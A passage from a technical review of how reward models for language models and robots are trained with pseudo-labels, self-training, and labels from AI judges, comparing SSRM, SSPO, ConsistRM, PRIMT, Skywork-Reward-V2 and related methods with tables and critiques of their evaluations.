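The paper also prints a few of the summaries selected with the reward models. In one example, a Reddit user asks whether a rule about how many people may share a rented house in Portland is a law or only a guideline. The gold model scores the summary selected with LENS at −0.8 and the other at −2.3. A person could reasonably have picked either, since both contain stray fragments of text and the lower-scoring one states the question more directly.

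*Limited Preference Data?* appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and its code is public. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments, and most of the evidence for LENS comes from one gold reward model.

### What LENS saves

Producing eight times the data for HH-RLHF took 0.2 hours with LENS and 3.6 hours with generated text. Including training, the totals were 0.4 and 5.2 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Tao and colleagues describe their generator as 16,000 times smaller, because the VAE has half a million parameters and Llama has 8 billion. But LENS still needs Llama to compute the embeddings for the training pairs and for every response the finished reward model scores.

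The saving is less than five hours of computing per reward model, which is useful to a team that trains many of them. For a single model, the human labels cost far more than the computing saved. At the price Banerjee and colleagues calculated, the 1,000 original comparisons alone would cost $1,300 to $1,550. The embeddings also come from one frozen language model. If that model changes during training, the team must recompute the embeddings and retrain both the VAE and the reward head. Tao and colleagues leave that case to future work.

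## Language models that label their own training pairs

Pseudo-labelling works differently for language models, where responses to a prompt replace segments of a robot's behaviour. The reward model usually starts from a large pretrained language model, so it can distinguish fluent answers from garbled ones before training on any comparisons. It also gives each whole response one score, instead of adding up a reward for each step. SURF's cropping has no real equivalent here, because cutting the end off an answer usually makes it worse. Unlabelled data is even easier to get than in robotics, since a model can generate as many responses to a prompt as researchers want.

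People often disagree about which response is better. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) report in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* that two annotators agree on about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. They treat that figure as roughly the highest accuracy a model could reach, but the real limit may be higher. If every pair were equally contentious and each annotator picked the majority answer 75.5% of the time, two annotators would agree on 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of pairs, but a model that always gave the majority answer would match a single annotator's label 75.5% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 63%. The true limit lies between these two figures, so a labeller that matches 65% of the labels on this dataset may be close to the best possible, whereas the same score on a robot task with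 a perfect scripted teacher would mean that 35% of its labels were wrong.

### Label, filter, retrain

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied the self-training cycle to language models and called the method SSRM. Their model reads a prompt with both responses and outputs the letter A or B. The probability of the letter serves as the confidence. Each round has four steps:

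1. The current model labels every unlabelled pair.
2. A filter keeps the labels with a confidence of at least 0.8.
3. The system adds them to the original labelled pairs.
4. A new model trains on the combined set for one pass and becomes the labeller for the next round.

He et al. start the new model from the original pretrained model, rather than the previous round's, to avoid overfitting. This also gives the pseudo-labels a stronger effect on training. A label accepted at a probability of 0.8 or higher pushes the model that made it with a strength of at most 0.2. A model that hasn't yet learned to rank the pair gives each answer a probability of about 0.5, so the same label pushes it more than twice as hard.

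He et al. trained their largest model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. They kept the labels on a sixteenth of the pairs and hid the other labels. The table gives average accuracy on the original RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. The number of pseudo-labels is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Training data | Original labels | Pseudo-labels | Accuracy |
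|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 52.0% |
| Labels only | 43,750 | 0 | 68.8% |
| Round 1 | 43,750 | 51,400 | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 43,750 | 247,000 | 82.8% |
| Round 3 | 43,750 | 308,000 | 84.2% |
| Labels only | 175,000 | 0 | 83.7% |
| Labels only | 700,000 | 0 | 86.2% |

After three rounds, the model scored about as well as one trained on four times as many labels. It came within two points of the model trained on all 700,000 labels, though training on only a quarter of those labels was enough to come within 2.5 points. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because every model made one pass through its data, so the third-round model trained on eight times as many pairs as the model with 43,750 labels.

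Coverage rose from 8% of the unlabelled pairs in the first round to 47% in the third. He and colleagues had the true labels for these pairs but didn't report how many pseudo-labels were right. They did publish calibration curves for a smaller model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which was underconfident after training on the labelled pairs alone and much better calibrated after three rounds. If that calibration holds for the accepted pairs, at least 80% of their labels should be right.

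Gemma started much lower, at 52.4% after training on 175,000 labels. Three rounds raised this to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% for training on every label. He and colleagues also tried PairRM, a small model that other researchers had already trained to compare responses. Three rounds with no new labels raised its accuracy from 58.0% to 70.1%.

### The best and worst of N responses

SSRM labels existing pairs, while West-of-N, which Pace and colleagues proposed in 2024, creates new ones. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a training pair.

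Suppose four responses get scores of 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.2. West-of-N pairs the first with the last, which gives the label most likely to be right among the six possible pairs. Their scores differ by 2.9, so the label has a confidence of 0.95 under the Bradley–Terry model. A pair made from the top two would have a gap of 0.7 and a confidence of only 0.67.

That pair is also the easiest to judge, and it gets easier as N grows. If scores are normally distributed, the average gap between the best and worst is 2.1 standard deviations for four responses and 3.5 for sixteen. The highest-scoring response is also the one the reward model is most likely to have overrated, as in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments. If the reward model favours long answers, West-of-N will tend to pair a long answer with a short one and strengthen that preference.

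The generated text that Tao and colleagues compared with LENS followed the same pairing rule, but its labeller had plenty of human labels. Their results therefore don't show how well the rule works when a reward model has only a few.

### Labelling one response at a time

Much of the text available for training consists of single answers, with no second response to compare. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, a method designed to use this text. SSPO labels an answer good if its reward exceeds a threshold and bad otherwise.

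SSPO doesn't train a separate reward model. It trains the chat model directly and calculates the reward from the probability that the chat model gives to a response:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, |y| is its length in tokens (words or parts of words), π is the chat model and β is a scaling constant. Training on labelled pairs raises the reward of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. SSPO then estimates the reward distribution of each group and chooses the threshold δ that would misclassify the fewest responses. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, some threshold separates the two groups.

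Each unpaired response then trains the model as if it had been compared with an imaginary response whose reward is δ. For a response labelled good, the loss is log(1 + e^(δ−r)), and for one labelled bad it is log(1 + e^(r−δ)). At first, only the labelled pairs contribute to the loss. During training, their weight falls and the weight of the unpaired responses rises.

SSPO labels every response, including the uncertain ones near the threshold that SSRM would discard. These uncertain responses get the most weight in training. A response whose reward is 0.1 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.48, while one whose reward is 3 above gets 0.05. (The paper's explanation reverses this, but its formula is clear.) This weighting reduces training on answers the model already ranks confidently, but it also gives more influence to labels that are likely to be wrong.

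The main test used 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unpaired answers from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The paper describes the UltraFeedback labels as human, though they come from GPT-4. The table shows how often, corrected for length, a GPT-4 judge preferred the answers of a trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reference answers. SimPO and DPO train a chat model directly on preference pairs, and SSPO uses SimPO's loss for its labelled pairs.

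| Method | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, pairs only | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| SimPO, also imitating the unpaired answers | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| DPO, pairs only | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| DPO, also imitating the unpaired answers | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise SSPO's lead over the best earlier method, which scored 18.2% with 611 pairs. Most of that lead comes from the extra text. Imitating every unpaired answer raised SimPO's score by 11.9 points, and labelling the answers good or bad added another 1.6. SSPO beat DPO with imitation by only 0.2 points. With 6,113 pairs, the pseudo-labels added 2.7 points over SimPO with imitation and 0.5 over DPO with imitation. With Llama 3 and 611 pairs, SSPO scored 14.8% and SSRM 14.9%.

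In a toy experiment, a model had to learn to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest. With ten labelled pairs and half the labels swapped, SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy. Labels that are right half the time contain no information about which word is better, so the score must come from something else, such as chance, the choice of settings or a preference the model already had. With 100 pairs, again with half the labels swapped, accuracy fell to 56.3%.

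### Scores that compare across prompts and users

A single threshold works only if rewards are comparable across prompts. Training on pairs doesn't guarantee this, as Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *PerSPL*. Suppose the two answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the answers to another prompt score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 would label both answers to the first prompt good and both answers to the second bad. LENS has a related problem when it pairs preferred and rejected responses from different prompts.

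PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero:

$$L_{\text{centre}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. In the example, the scores would become 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, and a threshold of zero would label all four answers correctly.

PerSPL is meant for reward models that learn individual users' tastes. One person may want a short summary and another a detailed one, so the same unlabelled response can need opposite labels. For each user, PerSPL fits a *calibrator*, a curve that never falls as the score increases and that turns a score into the probability that this user would prefer the response. It fits the curve only to the user's own labelled pairs, so a wrong pseudo-label can't directly push the calibrator towards accepting it. PerSPL then labels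 the responses whose probability is clearly high or low, discards the others, and trains a new reward model from scratch.

The calibrator still depends on the reward model because both are trained on the same labelled pairs. If the reward model fits all of a user's pairs and centres them well, every preferred response scores above zero and every rejected one below. The calibrator's output would then jump from 0% to 100% near a score of zero, giving nearly every unlabelled response a confident label. PerSPL's reward model is a small, simple layer on top of a frozen language model, which makes a perfect fit less likely. Setting aside some of each user's pairs for the calibrator would be safer, but users have few to spare.

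On Chatbot Arena, which has comparisons from real users, each user in the training set had 25 labelled pairs and each new user had 12. PerSPL ranked 83.0% of held-out pairs correctly for training users and 81.0% for new users. LoRe, an earlier method with the same kind of reward model, scored 81.3% and 78.4%. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. On summaries of Reddit posts with 100 labelled examples per user, PerSPL scored 70.7%, compared with 70.0% for the best earlier method and 65.3% for LoRe. Xu and colleagues gave every method the same labels, but they gave the unlabelled responses only to PerSPL. PerSPL also beat the best earlier method on two benchmarks with simulated users, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

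### Agreement with earlier rounds

PerSPL keeps pseudo-labels away from its calibrators, while *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for a label to change from one round to the next. Its reward model is *generative*, meaning it writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one. Such a model can make different choices on the same pair, so ConsistRM runs the model eight times and averages the choices, counting −1 for the first response and +1 for the second. It then adds the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label.

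Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response and three favour the second, for an average of −0.25. If three of the four earlier labels favoured the second response, their average is +0.5. The total is +0.25, so ConsistRM labels the second response as better, even though the current model's verdicts narrowly favour the first. If the total is zero, the pair gets no label.

The model is then trained with reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of +1 for each verdict that matches the label and −1 for each that doesn't, plus a bonus of 0.1 when a matching verdict comes with a critique similar to its other critiques of the same pair.

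This memory reduces sudden changes, but it can also preserve an early mistake. A pair that has had the same label in every earlier round can change label only if all eight new verdicts favour the other response. Pseudo-label accuracy still rose during training, from 80.25% at the start to 91.5% after 320 updates.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to select the training pairs, although they describe the method as needing none. They removed every pair that the model got right in all eight attempts, leaving 12,098 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Without the human labels, they couldn't have distinguished the removed pairs from those on which the model was unanimous but wrong.

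Across five benchmarks, Qwen3 averaged 70.9% before training, 73.5% with ConsistRM, and 72.5% when trained on the true labels. But ConsistRM also gave the model a bonus for similar critiques, which training on true labels did not. Without that bonus, ConsistRM scored 72.2%, slightly below training on true labels. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 70.3% with ConsistRM without the bonus and 69.8% with true labels. So on these benchmarks, pseudo-labels worked about as well as true ones.

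The remaining errors seem to have done little damage. When Liang and colleagues removed the pairs with wrong pseudo-labels and retrained, the average went from 73.5% to 73.3%. Basing the bonus on the model's confidence in its own wording worked much worse than basing it on agreement. It lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average on two benchmarks from 68.2% to about 65.5%.

### Written reasons for each label

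In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) add information to each pseudo-label by having a model write the reasons for it. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 40,500 comparisons with human feedback to explain, given a pair and its label, why the preferred response was better. They then used it to write explanations for a million labelled pairs from public datasets, and trained the first version of the reward model on the results.

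Three rounds of self-training followed, each with 500,000 new unlabelled examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In each round, the reward model labelled every pair several times. The system gave each pair its majority label, discarded pairs whose labels had low confidence, and passed the rest to the explanation model. It also discarded explanations that were too long or badly formatted. The reward model then trained on all the data so far, and after the last round it trained once more on the human-written explanations.

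The explanations help the reward model learn to reason about a pair before it gives a verdict, but they don't independently check the label. The explanation model receives the label first and is trained to justify it, so if the label is wrong, it argues for the worse response. When it writes several explanations, the system keeps the one most specific to the pair and label, but that explanation may still justify a wrong label. The repeated votes and the confidence threshold are therefore the main protection against wrong labels.

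On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle differences in content and style, the 8-billion-parameter version of GRAM-R² scored 85.7%. A generative reward model trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2%, and an ordinary one that outputs a score got 76.0%. On JudgeBench, the three scored 81.0%, 76.9% and 74.4%. (The paper's introduction claims gains of 6.9 and 10.1 points on RM-Bench, but those match a version that takes 16 votes on each pair. The single-answer gains are 6.5 and 9.7.)

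These gains don't come from pseudo-labels alone, because the generative model used for comparison had neither the explanations nor the larger model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of data and found the largest gains in the first 1.5 million examples, of which the first million had ordinary labels. The last million unlabelled examples added less.

### A probe on the model's activations

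Galatolo and Beloucif train a labeller on 500 human-labelled pairs, use it once to label up to 50,000 others, and train a chat model on the result. The labeller never learns from its own labels, so its mistakes can't build up over several rounds.

Their labeller is a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads:

$$f(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

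Here h is the list of activations at the last token of a response, and w and b are learned from the labelled pairs. The probe estimates the probability that each response is a preferred one and labels the response with the higher probability "better", with no confidence threshold. LENS also trains on a language model's activations, but takes them from the last layer, while the probe uses layers near the middle.

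The table shows the share of pairs each labeller got right. All the labellers use Qwen3 models, and the probe and the classifier use the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

| Labeller | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, asked which response is better | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Small model, fine-tuned as a classifier on 500 labels | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Linear probe, trained on 500 labels | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
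| 14-billion-parameter model, asked which response is better | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

When prompted directly, the small model does no better than guessing, even though its activations contain useful information about which response people prefer. The probe labels more accurately than the fine-tuned classifier on two datasets but is ten points less accurate on Nectar. Neither is accurate on HH-RLHF, where the probe, at 57.7%, would mislabel about 21,000 of 50,000 pairs. Training on that many pairs could average out random errors, but the probe computes every label from the same weighted sum, so it will tend to make the same mistake on similar responses.

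The probe may be most useful for people whose tastes differ from those chatbots learn in training. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, a pretrained model's average activations for preferred and rejected responses were clearly separate. In the version trained to be a helpful chatbot, the gap was much smaller or gone.

Galatolo and Beloucif report that chat models trained on the probe's labels consistently beat models trained directly on the same 500 human labels, and in most settings stayed competitive with models trained on 50 to 100 times as many human labels. The judge in these tests was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The HH-RLHF results call for caution because, in the table, a newer Qwen model of the same size agreed with that dataset's human labels no more often than chance. Such a judge might prefer a model's answers for reasons that have little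 to do with the preferences in the dataset.

### Which comparisons are fair

The scores below come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row. The last column lists what else differed between each method and its baseline.

| Method | Starting labels | Unlabelled data | Pseudo-label accuracy | Baseline | Method | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRM, He and colleagues | 43,750 | 656,250 pairs | – | 68.8%, same labels | 84.2% | Eight times as many training pairs |
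| SSPO, Lee and colleagues | 611 | 20,786 single answers | – | 25.1%, SimPO with imitation | 26.7% | Separately tuned settings |
| ConsistRM, Liang and colleagues | 12,098, to select pairs | The same 12,098 pairs | 80.25% to 91.5% | 72.5%, true labels | 73.5% | Critique bonus |
| GRAM-R², Wang and colleagues | 1 million, plus 40,500 with reasons | 1.5 million examples | – | 79.2%, same million labels | 85.7% | Written reasons from a larger model |
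| PerSPL, Xu and colleagues | 25 pairs per user | Shared single answers | – | 81.3%, LoRe | 83.0% | Score centring |
| Linear probe, Galatolo and Beloucif | 500 | 50,000 pairs | 57.7% on HH-RLHF | 56.5%, classifier | 57.7% | Size of the labeller |

The SSPO row, with a gain of 1.6 points, best isolates the effect of pseudo-labels because both methods use the same pairs, extra text and loss on the pairs. For ConsistRM, the fairest comparison is the version without the critique bonus, which scored 0.3 points below the model trained on true labels. SSRM's comparison with 175,000 labels, where the two models scored about the same, is more informative than the 15-point gain in the table. The GRAM-R² and PerSPL rows show that each method works as a whole, but not how much the pseudo-labels contributed. The probe row compares two ways of making pseudo-labels and doesn't measure the benefit of training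 on them.

### When more rounds or more pseudo-labels hurt

SSRM's average accuracy rose in every round, but some abilities got worse. RewardBench includes ordinary chat questions and a harder set with misleading answers. Llama 3's accuracy on the harder set rose from 52.9% to 64.0% in the second round, then fell to 59.2% in the third. PairRM's fell from 53.3% before self-training to 38.4% after two rounds, then rose to 43.0% after the third. He et al. think this happened because longer answers tend to be preferred in the ordinary set and simpler ones in the harder set, so a model that learns to favour length improves on the first and gets worse on the second. Average accuracy can hide a bias like this, which the model reinforces by training on its own labels.

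Gemma's reasoning accuracy fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in the first round, rose to 68.1% in the second and slipped to 66.3% in the third. By then its overall accuracy had nearly stopped improving, and the filter was accepting slightly fewer pairs than in the previous round.

Self-training can fail more seriously with fewer labels. Lee and colleagues ran three rounds of SSRM starting from 611 pairs, then used it to train Mistral. The model scored 5.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, while the four methods that trained only on the labelled pairs scored 7.5 or 7.6. With 6,113 pairs, SSRM scored 5.5. SSRM did better on the length-corrected comparison, beating SimPO with 611 pairs but not with 6,113. Lee and colleagues ran SSRM to compare it with their own method, so they may not have found its best settings. Still, He and colleagues started Llama 3 with about 70 times as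 many labels, and warn that a weak first model can spread its errors.

ConsistRM gives the clearest evidence that memory can prevent this. Without the labels from earlier rounds, Qwen3's average fell from 73.5% to 70.4%, slightly below its 70.9% before training. An older method that also takes a majority vote but has no memory raised the average to 71.7% but lowered accuracy on the RMB benchmark from 78.8% to 74.2%. Liang and colleagues attribute the older method's small overall gain to growing bias in its pseudo-labels late in training.

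SSPO's score also depends on how much weight the pseudo-labels get. With 6,113 labelled pairs, it scored 30.0% when the weight shifted gradually from labelled pairs to unpaired answers, 29.3% with an even split, and 27.5% when the unpaired answers had 90% of the weight from the start.

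## Labels from a separate judge model, and correction with a few human labels

A separate *judge* is usually a large language model or vision-language model that stays fixed during training. Its labels can contradict the reward model's predictions, which isn't possible when the reward model labels its own pairs. If the reward model gives segment A an 88% chance of being better and the judge picks B, the label pushes the segments' reward totals in B's favour with a strength of 0.88, just as a human label would. This corrects the reward model if the judge is right, but does as much damage as a mistaken human label if the judge is wrong.

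As with the linear probe, a fixed judge's errors don't build up from round to round, but they can be systematic. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer whenever two answers are about equally good. Labelling 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000 then gives the reward model a hundred times as much evidence that people like long answers, and a test on held-out pairs labelled by the same judge wouldn't reveal the bias.

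### How a judge labels a pair

The details vary between papers, but a careful version has five steps:

1. Give the judge the prompt or a description of the task, with the two segments in random order.
2. Ask for a written comparison first and a verdict second, and allow "no clear difference" as an answer.
3. Ask again with the order swapped.
4. Keep the majority verdict, and drop the pair if the verdicts conflict or the judge finds no difference.
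5. Train the reward model on the remaining labels with the usual loss.

The order matters because a judge may favor whichever segment comes first. If it always picks the first of two similar segments, showing each pair once in random order turns this bias into random errors, and half the labels on such pairs are wrong. Showing these pairs in both orders gives contradictory verdicts, so they are discarded. Like a confidence threshold, this raises label accuracy but removes close pairs from the data.

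The approach is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, and began with chatbots. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) credits the approach to Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who proposed mixing a language model's labels with human ones in 2022. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues explored AI labels as a cheaper alternative to human ones in *RLAIF*.

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to simulated robots by replacing PEBBLE's teacher with a vision-language model. The model gets a one-sentence goal and two images from the robot's attempts, writes a comparison, and then turns the comparison into a label. Asking for the label directly worked worse on three of four tasks. On six of seven tasks, including opening a drawer and straightening a rope but not folding a cloth, agents trained on the model's labels did at least as well as agents trained on labels from the benchmark's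 own reward. Asking the model to score single images from 0 to 1 instead worked worse on every task.

The judge made more errors when the two images showed similar progress, so many of its mistakes were on near ties, where they usually do less harm. To help the judge focus on the object, the researchers made the robot transparent in the images for the three arm tasks. A single image can't show speed or smoothness, so the method suits tasks where success is visible in a still image.

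### How often judges agree with people

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that on a benchmark of real human preferences between language-model answers, GPT-4o agreed with people on 67.7% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 67.3%. The judge in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* had a similar rate, 68%. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but people's disagreements with each other limit how high agreement can go. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model matched people on 77.3% of the same benchmark, so the limit there is above 68%, and a general-purpose judge isn't necessarily the best available predictor of human preferences.

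More reasoning can make a judge model much more accurate when one answer is objectively better. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 59.8% of pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 74.8% at its low reasoning setting and 86.2% at its high one.

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on about 80% of pairs of generated images. CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a caption, agreed on about 50%, no better than guessing. The pairs came from a dataset filtered for quality, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be lower.

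Qwen's errors were systematic. Its labels favoured images that kept to the artistic style in the prompt, while people often chose the more photorealistic image even when it didn't match part of the prompt. A reward model trained only on Qwen's labels would learn Qwen's bias.

### Two judges for one robot

*PRIMT* combines two judges because each misses things the other can detect. A language model reads the robot's states and actions as text, and a vision-language model looks at 10 to 20 frames from the same trajectory. In one pair of failed attempts to open a door, the frames looked alike, but the text showed that only one gripper had moved steadily towards the handle. In another pair, the coordinates looked equally good, but the frames showed one gripper grasping the hinge side of the door.

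Both judges use GPT-4o. The system asks each one several times, shuffling the order of the trajectories, and takes a majority vote. The confidence in that vote is

$$C=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average stated confidence of the majority})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of verdicts in the majority})$$

Suppose three of five verdicts favour A, with an average stated confidence of 0.9. The share is 0.6, so C is 0.75. This lowers the confidence when a judge reports high confidence but gives inconsistent verdicts.

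If the judges agree and at least one is confident, their label stands. If both have low confidence, the pair gets no label. If they conflict, the system gives more weight to the vision-language model when the frames look very different, and to the language model when one movement is much jerkier than the other, because that model's evidence should then be more reliable. The score for each model's choice is the model's confidence plus the size of the relevant difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus 1. If the vision-language model picks A with a confidence of 0.8 and the visual difference is 0.9, A scores 0.7. If the language model picks B with a confidence of 0.7 and the difference in jerkiness is 0.5, B scores 0.2, so the label favours A.

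PRIMT checked these rules on 200 pairs from a button-pressing task, labelled by human experts. Each judge became more accurate as its own kind of difference grew. But jerkiness measures only a small part of what text can reveal. Two equally smooth movements, one towards the door and one away from it, would count as hardly different.

### Starting trajectories and edited copies

An untrained robot's clips give a judge little to compare, so before training begins, *PRIMT* has a language model plan the task in steps and write a program for each step. Running the programs with different starting positions and settings, such as the height of the gripper, produces 200 trajectories. The system adds these to the buffer without treating them as good examples, so that the judges can compare them with the robot's own attempts. Even a failed reach for a button gives a clearer comparison than two random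 movements.

During training, the system also makes edited copies of preferred trajectories, like the earlier example with a hesitation before the grasp. The language model first identifies the steps that seem to explain the preference, then changes one of them and may smooth two or three steps on either side. The system discards copies that differ too much from the original. Of the rest, it keeps up to five per trajectory that the language-model judge ranks below the original.

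These pairs train the reward model with the usual loss and an extra one. With r for the original's reward at a step and r̃ for the copy's, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{edit}}=\sum_{\text{edited steps}}\log\bigl(1+e^{\tilde r_t-r_t}\bigr)+\sum_{\text{other steps}}(r_t-\tilde r_t)^2$$

The first part of the loss is lower when the model scores the original above the edited copy on the steps where they differ, and the second is lower when it scores them equally on the other steps. A reward model that scores each step separately already gives identical steps identical rewards, so the second part is zero wherever the copy really is unchanged. If only one step differs, the first part equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the pair, so the extra loss only gives the pair more weight. It can have a different effect only when the edit affects several steps.

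### What PRIMT's tests found

The team tested *PRIMT* on two standing and walking tasks and six arm tasks, with five runs each and up to 20,000 labels per run. It outperformed three methods that use only one kind of input: Wang and colleagues' method; RL-SaLLM-F, in which a language model also invents improved segments; and PrefCLM, which combines ten language-model evaluators. It came close to a scripted teacher and beat it on two tasks. Giving GPT-4o the text and images in one prompt worked poorly, so how the judgements were combined mattered.

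In ablations on two robot-arm tasks, performance fell sharply without the rules for combining the two judges. Without the starting trajectories, the robot learned more slowly but ended at about the same level. Removing the edited copies or the extra loss lowered the final success rate.

The team also compared the learned reward with the true reward at each step. In the table, 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than predicting the average reward everywhere, and negative values are worse than that.

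| Task | PRIMT | Edited copies, no extra loss | No edited copies | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Picking up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 | −1.50 |
| Pressing a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
| Opening a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 | −4.72 |

PRIMT has the closest match on all five tasks. On two of them, adding edited copies without the extra loss gave a worse match than using no edited copies. Since the extra loss does little when only one step differs, its large effect suggests either that the edits changed more than one step or that these pairs needed more weight. A test that gives these pairs more weight, without the extra loss, would distinguish between the two explanations.

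On a real robot arm, PRIMT succeeded in seven of ten trials at lifting a block and six of ten at stacking it, compared with four and two for PrefCLM. With ten trials per task, these differences could be due to chance.

The model calls cost $80 to $124 per task. The team estimates that 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000, at 5 to 10 cents each, and reports similar performance for over 90% less money. But the "human" labels in the performance comparison came from the scripted teacher, so the result doesn't show how PRIMT compares with using labels from people.

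### What checks an edited trajectory

An edited copy can be wrong because the robot couldn't perform it or because it isn't worse than the original. *PRIMT* has only a weak check for the first problem. It limits the size of the edit and smooths the steps around it, which makes sudden jumps less likely, but it doesn't test whether the edited motion obeys the laws of physics.

Suppose the hesitation is a five-step pause before the robot grasps the cube. If everything afterwards shifts five steps later, the copy no longer matches the original step by step, and the second part of the extra loss trains the reward model to give equal rewards to different moments. If the later steps keep their original timing, the robot must catch up within two or three smoothed steps, possibly faster than it can move.

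The programs that write the starting trajectories have a similar gap. The prompt for the door task asks the language model for smooth transitions, no collisions with the table, and actions that match the changes in position, but the paper does not describe replaying the results in the physics simulator.

PRIMT gets the label from the language-model judge, which uses the same model that made the edit, so the judge and the editor are likely to share blind spots. The judge can still reject an edit that clearly improved the movement. The vision-language judge, which caught the bad grasp on the door, is not used in this check. The check also shows less than the paper's description suggests. The edits are meant to reverse the original preference, but the judge compares the edited copy only with the original, not with the trajectory that had lost to it. A brief hesitation may make a good grasp slightly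 worse but still far better than a failed one.

A direct test would be easy on these benchmarks. Replaying the edited actions in the simulator would show whether the robot can follow them, and the true reward would show whether the result is worse.

### Human and model labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

For language models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* used people to guide the judges. It collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets and curated them in two stages.

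In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, which the team calls gold. A reward model trained on judge-labelled pairs was then tested on the gold set, and the system looked for similar unchecked pairs wherever it did badly. If p is the probability the reward model gives to the correct label, the system retrieves

$$k=8\ \text{ if } p\le 0.5,\qquad k=\lceil 8\,(1-p)\rceil\ \text{ if } p>0.5$$

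similar pairs. A gold pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight, one it ranks correctly at 60% brings in four, and one at 90% brings in one. This is nearly the opposite of SURF's rule, which adds labels where the reward model is already confident. Several language models then judged the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs.

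The second stage used no new human labels. The system kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label, and otherwise left the decision to the judges. A second filter used a reward model trained only on the gold pairs. In total, 26 million pairs passed.

In the ablations, quality mattered more than quantity, at least for data like this. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated ones didn't improve on the starting model. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the set, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Scores kept rising as the team added more curated pairs.

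Human input produced most of the gain in quality. In an experiment on the first round, human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points over the starting model, while filtering with language-model judges alone raised it by 0.1. Adding human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using judges without them.

The annotators who provided the human labels could use search engines and chatbots, as long as they made the final decision themselves. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, which is too small to interpret because reward models trained on the three sets of pairs in this test already differed by up to 0.6. The gain was 1.1 points with written guidelines for each pair and 3.2 with the full set of tools, so the benefit came more from careful checking than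 from having a person choose.

Some rejected pairs had labels that the curation had found wrong, and reversing those labels improved the results at every stage. A model trained with the reversed pairs averaged 88.6% across seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8% without them.

### Correcting the average loss

The Skywork team improves the labels themselves. Another approach keeps the judge's labels and uses a small human-labelled set to estimate how much they distort the loss. This is like weighing everyone in a crowd on a cheap scale, reweighing a few of them on an accurate one, and adjusting the crowd's average by the average difference.

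The judge labels all N pairs, including the n pairs that people have labelled. With ℓ for the loss on one pair, y for the judge's label and z for the human label, the corrected loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(y)\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}}\bigl[\ell(z)-\ell(y)\bigr]$$

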